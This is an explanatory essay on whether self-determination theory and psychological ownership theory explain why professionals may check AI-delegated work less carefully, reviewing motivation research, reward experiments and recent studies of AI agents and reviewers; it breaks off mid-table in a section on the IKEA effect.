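# Ownership, motivation and care in work delegated to AI: what self-determination theory explains

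## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a theory of human motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They argue that good motivation depends on meeting three needs: autonomy (acting by one's own will), competence (being effective) and relatedness (being connected to other people). People who hand professional work to an AI assistant often say that the result doesn't feel like theirs, and SDT seems to explain why. If the assistant does the part of the job that met those needs, little is left to make the result feel like their own. The theory also seems to predict that these people will check the result less carefully.

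Take an analyst at a consulting firm who owes a client a report on whether to enter a new market. The analyst writes a paragraph of instructions for an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps without asking for approval at each one. An hour later the agent returns thirty pages with tables and sources. The analyst reads the summary, scrolls through the rest, changes a heading and sends the report out under their own name. A table on page 19 uses a competitor's revenue from the wrong year, and the report's recommendation depends on that figure.

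*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) describes a programmer's version of the same case. A developer skims code that a language model wrote and approves it. The program later fails on a division by zero, which stops a student from enrolling at a university. Both cases are hypothetical, and in both a closer look would probably have caught the error. The dispute is over whether the analyst skimmed *because* the report didn't feel like theirs.

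### How professionals delegate in 2026

Agents can now take on whole jobs of this size. According to a November update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the best models finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The week refers to a human expert's working time, which is the starting point for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and not to how long the agent runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. People's role is increasingly to specify the work and then approve it.

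Software developers are furthest along in this change, which Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) followed over a year in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. They first read what four prominent programmers had written in 2025 about working with agents. All four decided for themselves what the software was for and whether the result was good enough. The researchers then surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026. Most of that division still held, but agent users now shared two activities with the agent that the 2025 programmers had kept to themselves, one involving planning and the other managing the information the agent works from. The sample is heavily German and represents no particular population, so it is better evidence of the shift's direction than of its size. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a similar split among its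 own staff in *Running an AI-native engineering org*. Claude handles style, catches bugs and adds tests, while people review where their expertise matters, for instance on legal risk or security-sensitive code.

Checking is still necessary. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models their research organization's regular tasks and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. The leading models scored 65% on average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Checking also takes time that the agents don't save. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that one person would need more than seven months to review 53 items produced by its agents, at three working days each.

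### The five links

The explanation for the analyst's skimming is a chain of causes with five links:

1. Delegating the work changes how far it meets the person's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness.
2. Where those needs go unmet, the person feels less strongly that the work is "mine".
3. With less of that feeling, motivation falls. The person finds the work less interesting, or cares less about it.
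4. With less motivation, felt responsibility falls, meaning the sense that one is answerable for how the work turns out.
5. A person who feels less responsible checks the output less carefully.

Each link can hold or fail independently of the others. An analyst who hates formatting and loves argument may find that delegation meets their needs better than before, so the first link fails. Another may feel no attachment to the report but still check every figure because they fear the client.

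Studies already show one link weakening while a neighboring link holds. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), participants prepared a professional case with or without AI support. They reported about the same control over decisions in every condition, but those with AI felt less ownership, whichever form the support took. Ownership therefore fell even though something close to autonomy did not. Camargo cites a study of 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which people felt that code was less theirs as the AI contributed more, while their willingness to accept accountability for it stayed comparatively stable. That would be a break between ownership and responsibility, well before the checking stage.

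Other results fit the chain better. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that a language model had written for them, and their level of ownership predicted whether they later started to act. This isn't yet evidence that feeling ownership causes people to act, and a personal goal is rather different from a client's report.

The length of the chain also matters, because in the simplest linear model, with no side routes, the effect of delegation on checking is the product of the effects of the five links. If each effect is 0.5 on a standardized scale, which is large by the usual standards of psychology, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even at 0.7 per link, it is only 0.17. All five links could therefore be real, and delegation could still make almost no difference, by this route, to whether the analyst catches the table on page 19.

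People may also check an agent's work poorly for reasons that don't involve the feeling of ownership. They monitor a machine less closely when it has usually been right (automation complacency), and thorough checking may take too much effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with verification when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. So even a well-designed study showing that people check AI output badly does not by itself support the claim.

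Finally, causation may run the other way, with indifference leading people to delegate. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. The tasks that didn't feel like their own were more often routine ones, such as emails and formatting, which people could have done themselves but chose to hand over. One respondent described such a task as something they would rather not have had to do at all. If the analyst never cared about this report, that indifference explains both the delegation and the skimming. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users, so it can raise this possibility but can't establish how common it is.

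### Four things called "ownership"

People use the word "ownership" for at least four things, and the analyst could have any one of them without the others.

- *The feeling that the work is mine.* This is psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines as the feeling that something is "mine", independent of legal ownership.
- *The public claim to authorship.* The analyst's name is on the cover.
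- *Answerability for the outcome.* If the client loses money, the client will call the analyst.
- *Legal title.* The contracts settle whether the report belongs to the firm or to the client. It may well never have belonged to the analyst.

In the five links, "ownership" means only the feeling that the work is mine. The other three senses matter because it is easy to confuse one with another.

People's claims to authorship are a poor guide to whether they feel ownership of the work. Camargo points to research by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still publicly declared themselves its authors. Conversely, one respondent in a study by Wei and colleagues was proud of work done with AI but wary of mentioning the AI because of the stigma. Whether people disclose AI use depends a good deal on their colleagues and clients, so a researcher can't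 infer from it how much ownership they feel.

Answerability is easier to confuse with the feeling that something is "mine", because professionals often call it "ownership". Among the four programmers whom Ververs and colleagues studied, Armin Ronacher holds that ownership stays with the human even when the AI wrote the code, and for Simon Willison ownership means delivering code that has been shown to work. Both are describing answerability, and a developer could agree with them without feeling any attachment to the code.

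Answerability includes both accountability, an arrangement under which someone else can demand an explanation and impose consequences, and felt responsibility, the person's own sense of being responsible. Almost all the developers in the 2026 survey agreed that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. People can sincerely believe this should be so while feeling little responsibility for a particular file. One person in the survey by Wei and colleagues said of a codebase they barely understood, "I don't even feel responsible for it". The fourth link in the chain concerns felt responsibility, so agreement that developers should be accountable doesn't count against it.

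A developer who says "it is not my code anymore" is describing how they relate to the code. Camargo notes that the developer is not assigning legal ownership to the model.

Questionnaires can also blur these senses. *The New Social Image* (2026) measures psychological ownership at work with three subscales: territoriality (reluctance to share), self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to do the task) and accountability (a sense of duty and responsibility). Self-efficacy is very close to what SDT calls competence, and accountability is close to felt responsibility. If a researcher added the three into one score, it would combine parts of the first, second and fourth links, and ownership would "predict" responsibility partly because the score already included it. The study avoids this by analyzing each subscale separately. Territoriality was generally higher when the AI was less proactive, whereas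 accountability was higher only when the AI was both less proactive and highly competent.

### Delegators and third-party reviewers

The analyst is a delegator, someone who gave the work to the AI and checks what comes back. If the firm instead sends the report to a colleague for quality control, that colleague is a third-party reviewer, someone who did not ask for the output and would not have written the report anyway.

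The claim fits the analyst who delegated the report much better than the colleague who reviews it. The analyst gave up a report they would otherwise have written and perhaps been proud of. The colleague gave up nothing, so if they check badly, the cause can't be that delegation made their own work feel foreign. Perhaps the reviewing is dull or endless. The analyst also knows what the client wanted and what the instructions left out, while the colleague has to work this out from the document. For both reasons, a finding about one may not apply to the other.

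In real workplaces, one person can hold more than one of these roles. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup where a technical lead directed many coding agents at once and two engineers reviewed the results. From 3 October to 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, excluding automatic updates. In 185 cases, an engineer's account approved a change that the lead's agents had submitted, which makes the engineers third-party reviewers. But one of them had review agents read the code and draft the review, then validated their findings, so this engineer was also a delegator of the review. The same engineer gave only 2 out of 5 to the statement that they know whether a person or an agent prepared a change. A reviewer who is unsure of this can hardly adjust their care to who did the work.

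### What would count as a measure of checking

Checking here means the effort a person puts into finding errors before accepting the AI's output. Researchers can measure it by the time spent, the amount of material read, or the errors caught.

An approval doesn't show whether anyone checked the change. For 71 of the 263 changes at Manji's company, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the lead's account, and nobody can now establish whether the lead or the agent made the decision. Written reviews are also weak evidence of care, because review agents draft such texts. On 14 October, for example, one engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The median time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours as the approval rules tightened, but those hours include waiting for automated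 tests and for other changes, so they don't measure time spent reading.

Asking people is more direct. Manji asked the two engineers to rate the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and they gave it 3 and 4 out of 5. Manji was also their manager, which may have affected their answers, and two people can only serve as an illustration.

Effort and results need separate measures because they don't rise in proportion. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts containing planted errors, with a limit on how many times it could look something up. Nine lookups covered every line. The reviewer caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Going from one lookup to three tripled the effort but raised the share of errors caught by only half. Because the reviewer was an AI model, these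 results aren't direct evidence about people. Planting errors is also useful because when a person finds nothing wrong in ordinary AI output, a researcher who doesn't know how many errors it contained can't tell whether the person didn't look or there was nothing to find.

What people check the output against also matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an agent that carried out tasks on a computer, and on one task ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and believed it. Measured by the amount of material read, this counted as checking, but the participant relied on the agent's own record. Both of Manji's engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the change itself, such as real data or boundary values.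 One of them caught a faulty test this way when it failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine, although the automated check had passed. The equivalent for the analyst is to open the competitor's annual report, because rereading page 19 would only show that the table is consistent with itself.

"Less carefully" also needs a comparison. Spending ten minutes checking an agent's report may be sensible if the agent is nearly always right, but would be negligent if it were often wrong. A fair test of the claim compares people who face the same risk of error and the same stakes, and who differ only in how much the output feels like theirs. Comparing AI-written work with self-written work doesn't do this, because people who wrote a report themselves also know where they guessed and would check there first whether or not they felt attached to it.

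## How self-determination theory explains motivation at work

SDT starts from the premise that people naturally take on challenges, adopt the values around them and thrive, as long as their surroundings meet three needs. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) explains that something counts as a need only if meeting it contributes to intrinsic motivation, internalization and well-being beyond the effect of meeting the other needs. Power, money and fame are only desires by this standard, because people can do well without them. The standard also implies that people who say they don't care about autonomy should still benefit from having it, so researchers usually ask how far a job meets a need rather than how strongly the person wants it met.

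More precisely, the three needs are:

- *Autonomy*: acting with a sense of ownership of one's behavior and feeling psychologically free. This doesn't require independence from other people's wishes. If a manager asks an employee to finish a task over lunch and the employee willingly agrees, the need is met. If the employee would rather go out and feels forced to stay, it isn't.
- *Competence*: feeling a sense of mastery over one's environment and developing new skills.
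- *Relatedness*: feeling connected to at least some other people, caring for them and having them care in return.

The "ownership" in the definition of autonomy means ownership of an action, not of its product. An analyst who freely decides to delegate a market report to an AI agent owns that decision, but may or may not feel that the report is theirs. That feeling is called psychological ownership, and the definition of autonomy doesn't cover it. Competence is the feeling of being effective, so an analyst can have it while overlooking a wrong revenue figure in the report.

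### Six types of motivation

Many older theories of work motivation ask only how much motivation a person has. SDT also asks what kind it is, and it orders six types by how far the person acts by their own will. Suppose a lawyer has to review a forty-page supply contract before a client signs it. From least to most self-determined, the lawyer's motivation could be:

1. *Amotivation.* The lawyer sees no reason to do the review, perhaps because the client will sign whatever it says, and turns the pages without taking them in.
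2. *External regulation.* The lawyer reads the contract because the supervising partner will ask about it, or because a bonus depends on it.
3. *Introjected regulation.* The lawyer would feel ashamed to miss something, or wants to prove that they can handle a contract this size. The pressure now comes from inside.
4. *Identified regulation.* The lawyer thinks it important that the client doesn't sign a ruinous termination clause. The reading may still be tedious.
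5. *Integrated regulation.* Careful reading is part of who this lawyer is, and it fits with the rest of what they value.
6. *Intrinsic motivation.* The lawyer enjoys working out how the clauses interact.

The four types between amotivation and intrinsic motivation are all extrinsic, because in each case the lawyer wants some result other than the reading itself. SDT researchers call external and introjected regulation "controlled", and identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation "autonomous". So a person can do something for an extrinsic reason and still do it autonomously. This matters for checking, which few people do for enjoyment. A person can also have several types of motivation at once. The lawyer might enjoy reading the contract, believe the review matters and want the bonus.

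Integrated regulation makes sense in theory, but researchers have struggled to measure it. Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, found that it correlated at 0.70 with identified regulation and at 0.75 with intrinsic motivation. They recommend that questionnaire studies leave it out until there is a better way to measure it.

### How a duty becomes one's own

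Internalization moves a person along the scale. Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, define it as taking in a behavior that other people first regulated and coming to regulate it oneself. A trainee lawyer might at first check every defined term in a contract only because a supervisor reviews the work. After a while, the trainee feels guilty about skipping one. Then a client loses a dispute over a badly defined term, and the trainee sees what the checking is for. Years later, the lawyer would be uncomfortable sending out an unchecked contract, even if no one was looking.

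According to SDT, people internalize a duty more readily when the setting meets their needs. It would help the trainee if the supervisor explained the reason for the rule, and if the trainee could do the checking well and respected the people who cared about it. The scale describes degrees of internalization, and people don't have to pass through every stage. They also don't have to end up enjoying the duty, so the experienced lawyer may endorse checking completely and still find it dull.

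The evidence fits only part of this account. In the 2016 review by Van den Broeck and colleagues, which pooled 119 samples of workers, the three needs together explained 19% of the differences between people in identified regulation, but only about 1% each for external and introjected regulation. This leaves the needs' role unclear when internalization begins, as a person moves from obeying a rule to feeling guilty about breaking it. The reviewers acknowledge that, on a rigid reading of SDT's own test, this result could disqualify all three as basic needs.

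They suggest that the studies measured the wrong thing, because failing to satisfy a need may differ from actively frustrating it, and most questionnaires didn't separate the two. Frustration may be what produces controlled motivation. In delegated work, an afternoon of approving an agent's routine output might add little to an analyst's sense of competence, but having to sign off on an analysis they can't follow could damage it.

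### Cognitive evaluation theory and the reward experiments

Cognitive evaluation theory, a part of SDT, explains how events change intrinsic motivation. It holds that the effect of a reward, a deadline or a manager's comment depends on how people interpret it. If an event feels controlling, it reduces people's sense of autonomy and therefore their intrinsic motivation. Signs that they are incompetent also reduce intrinsic motivation, while signs that they are doing well increase it. The same event can push motivation in both directions. A bonus for excellent work puts pressure on people but also shows them that they are good at their job, so its net effect depends on which meaning is stronger.

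The founding evidence comes from a 1971 paper by Deci, *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Deci had 24 students assemble shapes from the pieces of a Soma puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each shape they completed. There was no other payment. In the middle of every session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could read magazines, carry on with the puzzle or do anything else they liked. An observer timed how long they spent on the puzzle during this break, when they had no outside reason to work on it.

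In the first session, the students who would later be paid spent an average of 248 seconds of this free time on the puzzle. That rose to 314 seconds in the second session, when they were paid, and fell to 199 in the third, when they no longer were. The unpaid students went from 214 to 206 to 242 seconds. Between the first and third sessions, the paid group's time fell by about 50 seconds and the unpaid group's rose by 28. With only twelve students in each group, this difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. In another experiment in the same paper, Deci used praise instead of money, and the praised students' intrinsic motivation tended to rise relative to that of students who received no praise.

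Many experiments followed, and *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 of them. Rewards for engaging in a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with people who were not rewarded. The reduction was 0.36 for completing the task and 0.28 for performing it well. If both groups follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people spend more time on the task than the average rewarded person. Rewards had much smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was, with reductions of 0.15 for engagement and 0.17 for completion. Positive feedback increased intrinsic motivation, as the theory predicts.

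Judy Cameron and David Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis had already found nearly the opposite, that the undermining effect was minimal and of little consequence for education policy. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the analysis was seriously flawed, partly because it mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, where there was no interest for a reward to undermine. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, then separated the two and found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks. For interesting tasks, they found harm mainly when people expected a tangible reward that was only loosely tied to how well they did.

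Some critics also argued that rewards make people feel *more* self-determined. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, answered that these critics had confused locus of control with locus of causality. A person has an internal locus of control if they believe that results depend on what they do. Locus of causality concerns whether they feel that they are the origin of their own actions. A salesperson on commission may be sure that effort brings in money and still feel pressured by the commission. Likewise, the participants in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* who kept control over decisions could still have had little autonomy in SDT's sense.

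A newer analysis, Lehtivuori's *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023), mostly supports Deci's side on the laboratory evidence. Across 142 randomized experiments, it found an overall effect of −0.28 on freely chosen time. Rewards for engagement (−0.42) and completion (−0.48) reduced this time the most, while positive feedback increased it (0.33). The effects on reported interest were again weak, and rewards for good performance slightly increased it (0.11). Across 42 samples from real workplaces, the analysis found no significant overall association between rewards and intrinsic motivation. The correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation was only 0.05, but it was −0.10 where employees experienced the pay as more controlling than informative.

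The undermining effect is real, but it is clearest in the laboratory, for tasks that people already liked. Cognitive evaluation theory can reasonably be extended to AI agents by treating the agent as another event that people can experience as controlling or as a sign of their incompetence. The experiments don't test this extension, because they studied rewards and no participant handed the puzzle to someone else. Delegation also can't undermine the analyst's enjoyment of checking tables if the analyst never enjoyed it.

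### Motivation and performance at work

The relevant outcome for the table on page 19 is how well people do their work. The most useful source on this is the 2021 meta-analysis by Van den Broeck and colleagues, which covers 124 samples of working adults. The table below gives its correlations between each type of motivation and job performance, corrected for unreliable measurement.

| Type of motivation | Correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
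|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | −0.28 | −0.32 to −0.24 | 10 |
| External | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 | 29 |
| Introjected | 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 25 |
| Identified | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 | 27 |
| Integrated | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.35 | 4 |
| Intrinsic | 0.36 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 43 |

Intrinsic motivation was the best predictor of most outcomes, such as engagement, job satisfaction and burnout. For performance, however, Van den Broeck and colleagues found that identified regulation was a stronger predictor than intrinsic motivation, using a method that divides the explained differences among overlapping predictors. The researchers suggest that believing in the value of a task may sustain effort better than enjoying it does, especially when the work becomes tedious or stressful.

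This matters for the claim that people are bad at checking work they don't feel they own. Checking a thirty-page report is often dull, so even a conscientious analyst may have little intrinsic motivation to do it. If people get through dull work because of identified regulation, an analyst who no longer enjoys producing reports could still check them well, as long as they think a correct report matters. The third link in the chain, from weaker ownership to lower motivation, would then explain poor checking only if weaker ownership made people care less about the report, not just enjoy the work less.

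The evidence for identified regulation's advantage is limited, though. The two confidence intervals overlap, and the two types of motivation correlate at 0.77, so people who have one usually have the other. Both types were also more weakly correlated with performance among white-collar workers, who resemble the analyst, at 0.30 for identified regulation and 0.24 for intrinsic motivation. On the other hand, studies that found small correlations between intrinsic motivation and performance seem to have gone unreported more often, so the figure of 0.36 may be too high.

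The 2021 data also couldn't separate the quality of work from the quantity. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, separated them using 183 samples with 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. When they considered intrinsic motivation and incentives together, intrinsic motivation better predicted quality and incentives better predicted quantity. They had expected this because high-quality work tends to be complex and to require personal investment, whereas someone can assemble many boxes through persistence alone. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less when incentives were tied directly to performance.

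By this division, finding the error on page 19 is a matter of quality and approving twelve reports by Friday is a matter of quantity, so a firm that pays for approvals should expect more of them. The result doesn't show that intrinsic motivation is the key to good checking, because Cerasoli and colleagues compared only intrinsic motivation with incentives. They acknowledge that this simplifies SDT's scale, and they did not analyze identified regulation separately. The two meta-analyses therefore leave open whether enjoyment or a sense of importance better predicts the quality of dull work, which is the question here.

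### Which needs matter for performance

The 2016 review also covers how the three needs relate to motivation and performance. Autonomy was the best predictor of intrinsic motivation, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for relatedness and 0.32 for competence. Task performance correlated most strongly with competence (0.40), followed by autonomy (0.29) and relatedness (0.26). Competence was also the best predictor of effort, although that finding comes from only three samples. Delegation that leaves people free but makes them feel less capable could therefore harm their performance more than their enjoyment.

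A rough calculation suggests that most of the 0.40 correlation between feeling competent and performance comes from something other than the motivational routes SDT proposes. If feeling competent improved performance only by making work more enjoyable, and all the correlations were causal, the expected figure would be 0.32 × 0.36, or about 0.12. The route through identified regulation gives 0.31 × 0.43, or about 0.13. The two routes overlap heavily, so they can't simply be added, and even their sum would fall well short of 0.40. The obvious alternative explanation is that people who feel competent often are competent. An analyst who feels lost in an agent's report may miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them, however motivated they are.

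### Criticisms of the theory

Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed sixty meta-analyses that tested parts of SDT. But in most of the workplace studies, the same people answer questions about their needs, their motivation and often their performance in a single questionnaire. Someone in a good mood may give high ratings to all three. Pooling more studies averages out chance errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share.

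The wording of a questionnaire can create a correlation between needs and motivation. The most widely used questionnaire on needs at work includes the item "I enjoy the challenge my work provides", which describes intrinsic motivation rather than a need. According to the 2016 review, competence correlated with job satisfaction at 0.71 when measured with this questionnaire. The correlation was 0.29 with a newer questionnaire that avoids such items. A study of AI users that relied on the older questionnaire could easily conclude that unmet needs cause low motivation when it had partly measured the same thing twice.

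Defenders of SDT can reply that nobody is better placed than the worker to report whether they feel free or competent. They can also cite evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires alone. Deci measured students' interest by what they did with eight free minutes, and Gagné and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which interventions to support people's needs improved motivation and work outcomes. These replies support the general claim that needs affect motivation more than they support any estimate of the size of the effect, since the reward experiments found quite different effects on behavior and on reported interest.

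Some psychologists also dispute that the needs are universal. They argue that people benefit mainly from the needs their culture values, so autonomy would matter less in a collectivist society. SDT's defenders answer that autonomy means willingness, not individualism, and a person can willingly follow a group norm. Gagné and colleagues add that researchers have found the needs across cultures, but the workplace evidence is thinner. In 2016, Van den Broeck and colleagues found too few studies outside individualistic cultures to test the needs properly. In 2021, they could compare types of motivation, and only 7 of 47 correlations differed clearly between Western and Eastern samples. One of the differences was large: intrinsic motivation correlated with engagement at 0.75 in individualistic cultures and at 0.45 in collectivistic ones. The general pattern seems to hold reasonably well across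 cultures, though the size of the effects may differ.

Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach raise the most fundamental objection in *A Critique of Motivation Constructs to Explain Higher-Order Behavior* (2024). They argue that psychologists treat motivation as a cause of behavior without explaining what it is or how it produces the behavior, which makes it a black box. For example, a psychologist who says that an analyst skimmed a report because of a lack of motivation may only be describing the skimming in other words. Murayama and Jach want researchers to study the underlying mental processes, such as how people learn what is rewarding and decide what to do next. "Motivation" would then be a name for a pattern that emerges from those processes rather than their cause.

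SDT can partly answer the charge of circularity. An explanation is circular only if the behavior is the sole evidence for the motive, and in the reward experiments it wasn't. Deci first paid some students and not others, and the theory predicted which group would lose interest. A theory can make useful predictions like this without describing the mechanism behind the behavior.

Self-determination theory's (SDT's) lack of a detailed mechanism matters more when the theory has to cover a new situation, such as delegating work to an AI agent. If the agent's last twenty reports were correct, the analyst who reviews them may have learned that reading past the summary rarely turns up errors, and automation complacency would explain why they stop there. An SDT researcher could record low motivation to check in the same analyst. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they suggest different remedies.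 If the analyst is responding to the agent's record, planting a few errors for them to find might restore their attention, even if the report feels no more like their own.

### What the theory predicts about delegation

SDT predicts that delegation does no harm if people choose it freely, hand over only drudgery, and remain effective at the work they keep. An analyst who chooses to hand over the formatting but still writes the argument meets these conditions if they can still tell when a table looks wrong. They may become more motivated, as long as delegating doesn't reduce their contact with colleagues.

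The theory predicts the most harm when all of this is reversed. The firm orders its analysts to use the agent for everything and counts the reports they send out. The agent takes over the research and the argument, which the analysts used to enjoy, and they no longer understand the results well enough to defend them. Each analyst now exchanges messages with a machine instead of talking through drafts with the others.

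Many real cases probably fall in between. An analyst might freely delegate the argument itself because the agent is faster and the deadline is close. Their autonomy may be fine, but they lose the part of the job that made them feel skilled. SDT holds that satisfying one need can't make up for neglecting another, so it predicts that this analyst will lose some intrinsic motivation despite having chosen to delegate. A researcher who only asked whether people use AI voluntarily would miss this loss.

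People can have different motives for checking a report than for writing one, so checking has to be considered separately. SDT predicts that an analyst who thinks correct figures are vital will keep checking them, even without enjoying the reports. It predicts worse checking if the analyst stops seeing the point of it, feels unable to judge the output, or does it only because a form requires a signature. The near-zero correlation between external regulation and performance suggests that requiring a signature will not, by itself, improve checking much. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes* (2021), a meta-analysis of studies in education, also reports no association between external regulation and either performance or persistence.

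Experience should matter too. The senior lawyer who internalized careful checking over many years still values it when reviewing an agent's work. A trainee who has delegated contract work from the first week may never see a badly drafted clause cause a dispute, and may know checking only as a rule the firm imposes. If SDT is right about internalization, the trainee is more likely to check badly, even if both feel equally little attachment to the agent's draft.

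## How people come to feel that work is theirs

SDT can explain why an analyst enjoys a report less after delegating it, but it doesn't directly explain why the report feels like someone else's, because ownership isn't one of its three needs. The management researchers Pierce, Kostova and Dirks proposed a separate theory of how employees come to feel that a job, a project or a whole company is theirs in *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations* (2001), and developed it further in *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003).

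They start with why people want things to be theirs at all. Their working paper from about 1998, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, gives three motives:

- *Effectance.* People like to act on their surroundings and see that they have had an effect.
- *Self-identity.* People use what they own to define themselves and to show others who they are.
- *Having a place.* People want somewhere to feel at home, which can be a job as well as a house.

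Whether people come to feel that something is theirs depends partly on the thing itself. It has to interest them, and they have to be able to shape it and get to know it. A report by an AI agent can meet these conditions, because the analyst can read and rewrite any part of it. If the report still doesn't feel like theirs, the reason is probably what they did with it.

### Three routes to ownership

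One route to feeling ownership is control. The more influence people exercise over something, the more they experience it as part of themselves. Pierce and colleagues therefore expected employees to feel more ownership where they have discretion and take part in decisions, and less in centralized organizations with many formal rules. When the analyst delegates the market report, the agent chooses the sources, the competitors to compare and the order of the argument. The analyst could still reject any of these choices, but the theory is about control that people exercise, so the power to reject them probably adds little to the feeling of ownership if the analyst never uses it.

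People also come to feel that something is theirs when they know it intimately. Pierce and colleagues borrow the philosopher Simone Weil's example of a gardener who, after working a garden for long enough, feels that it belongs to them. The analyst who reads only the summary lacks this familiarity with the report and doesn't know which sources the agent discarded or which estimates are shaky.

The remaining route is investment of the self, meaning the time, ideas, skill and energy a person puts into something. Creating a thing is the most obvious way to invest oneself in it, and Pierce and colleagues suspect it is the most powerful. Complex work leaves more room for a person's own ideas and style than routine work. The analyst's investment in the report was one paragraph of instructions and a changed heading.

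Pierce and colleagues write as if any one of these routes could be enough to make people feel that work is theirs. If so, delegation would have to weaken all three before the feeling disappeared. The analyst could also restore one afterwards, for example by asking the agent to rebuild the argument around the analyst's own hypothesis, or by reading the sources.

Li, Xian and Du (2026), in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, apply the three routes to students and argue that leaving the reasoning to AI may block all three. They interviewed 50 students at five Chinese universities. The students said work still felt like their own when they planned it before using AI, judged the AI's output, revised it in their own voice and could explain their final decisions. Interviews can't show that planning produced this feeling, because students who already cared about an assignment may have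 been more likely to plan it.

The knowledge route also complicates the claim that ownership makes people check more carefully. An analyst who reads all thirty pages and traces the figures to their sources gets to know the report well, so checking should make the report feel more like theirs. A study that found more careful checking among people with stronger ownership would still have to show which came first. The same is true of responsibility. In the chain, ownership leads to felt responsibility, but Pierce and colleagues also expected that people who are responsible for something put care and energy into it and end up feeling that it is theirs.

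### Where the two theories part

Ownership theory and SDT overlap most on effectiveness. Ownership theory's effectance motive is close to SDT's need for competence, and in both theories people benefit from seeing that their actions work. The theories also overlap on control, since a job with a lot of discretion tends to support autonomy and also gives people control, which can lead them to feel the work is theirs. But a person can have autonomy without control, or control without autonomy, because autonomy in SDT means acting willingly, while control in ownership theory means shaping the work.

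An analyst who gladly hands the report to AI to spend the day with clients keeps their autonomy. But they know little about the report and put little into it, so ownership theory predicts that it won't feel like theirs. Suppose instead that a client forbids AI and a manager orders a reluctant analyst to write the report over a weekend. The analyst's autonomy suffers, but by Monday they have made hundreds of choices about the report and know every table in it. The theory predicts that it will feel very much like theirs, even if they resented writing it.

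SDT also has no need that corresponds to intimate knowledge, and ownership theory has no route that corresponds to relatedness. Feelings of competence and ownership can move in opposite directions too. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The convergence paradox* that when people come to see AI output as following a common template, they can become more confident of producing competent work with AI while their sense of authorship weakens. Their article is a conceptual analysis without new data, but an analyst who now produces polished reports on markets they don't understand might plausibly feel both more capable and less like the author.

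These differences matter for the second link in the chain, the claim that unmet needs weaken ownership. Delegation may weaken ownership directly, by closing the routes to it, even if every need is met. Unmet needs and weak ownership would then often occur together because delegation causes both, so finding them together in AI users would not show that one leads to the other.

### The IKEA effect

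In the best-known experiments on investment, reported in *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found that people overvalue what they have made themselves. In the first experiment, some of the 52 participants, chosen at random, assembled a plain IKEA storage box, while the rest inspected an identical box that was already assembled. Everyone then bid for their box. The researchers would draw a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at that price, so people did best by bidding exactly what the box was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the $0.48 the others bid.

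In the next experiment, builders bid $0.23 for their own origami frogs and cranes, while other people bid only $0.05 for the same pieces. Other people bid $0.27 for experts' origami, so the beginners valued their own work nearly as highly as outsiders valued the experts'. In a small follow-up with 14 students, builders expected others to bid about as much for their cranes as they bid themselves, which suggests they didn't see the extra value as sentimental.

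Effort alone wasn't enough. In an experiment with small Lego sets, participants bid on their own set and on a partner's:

| What the participant did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
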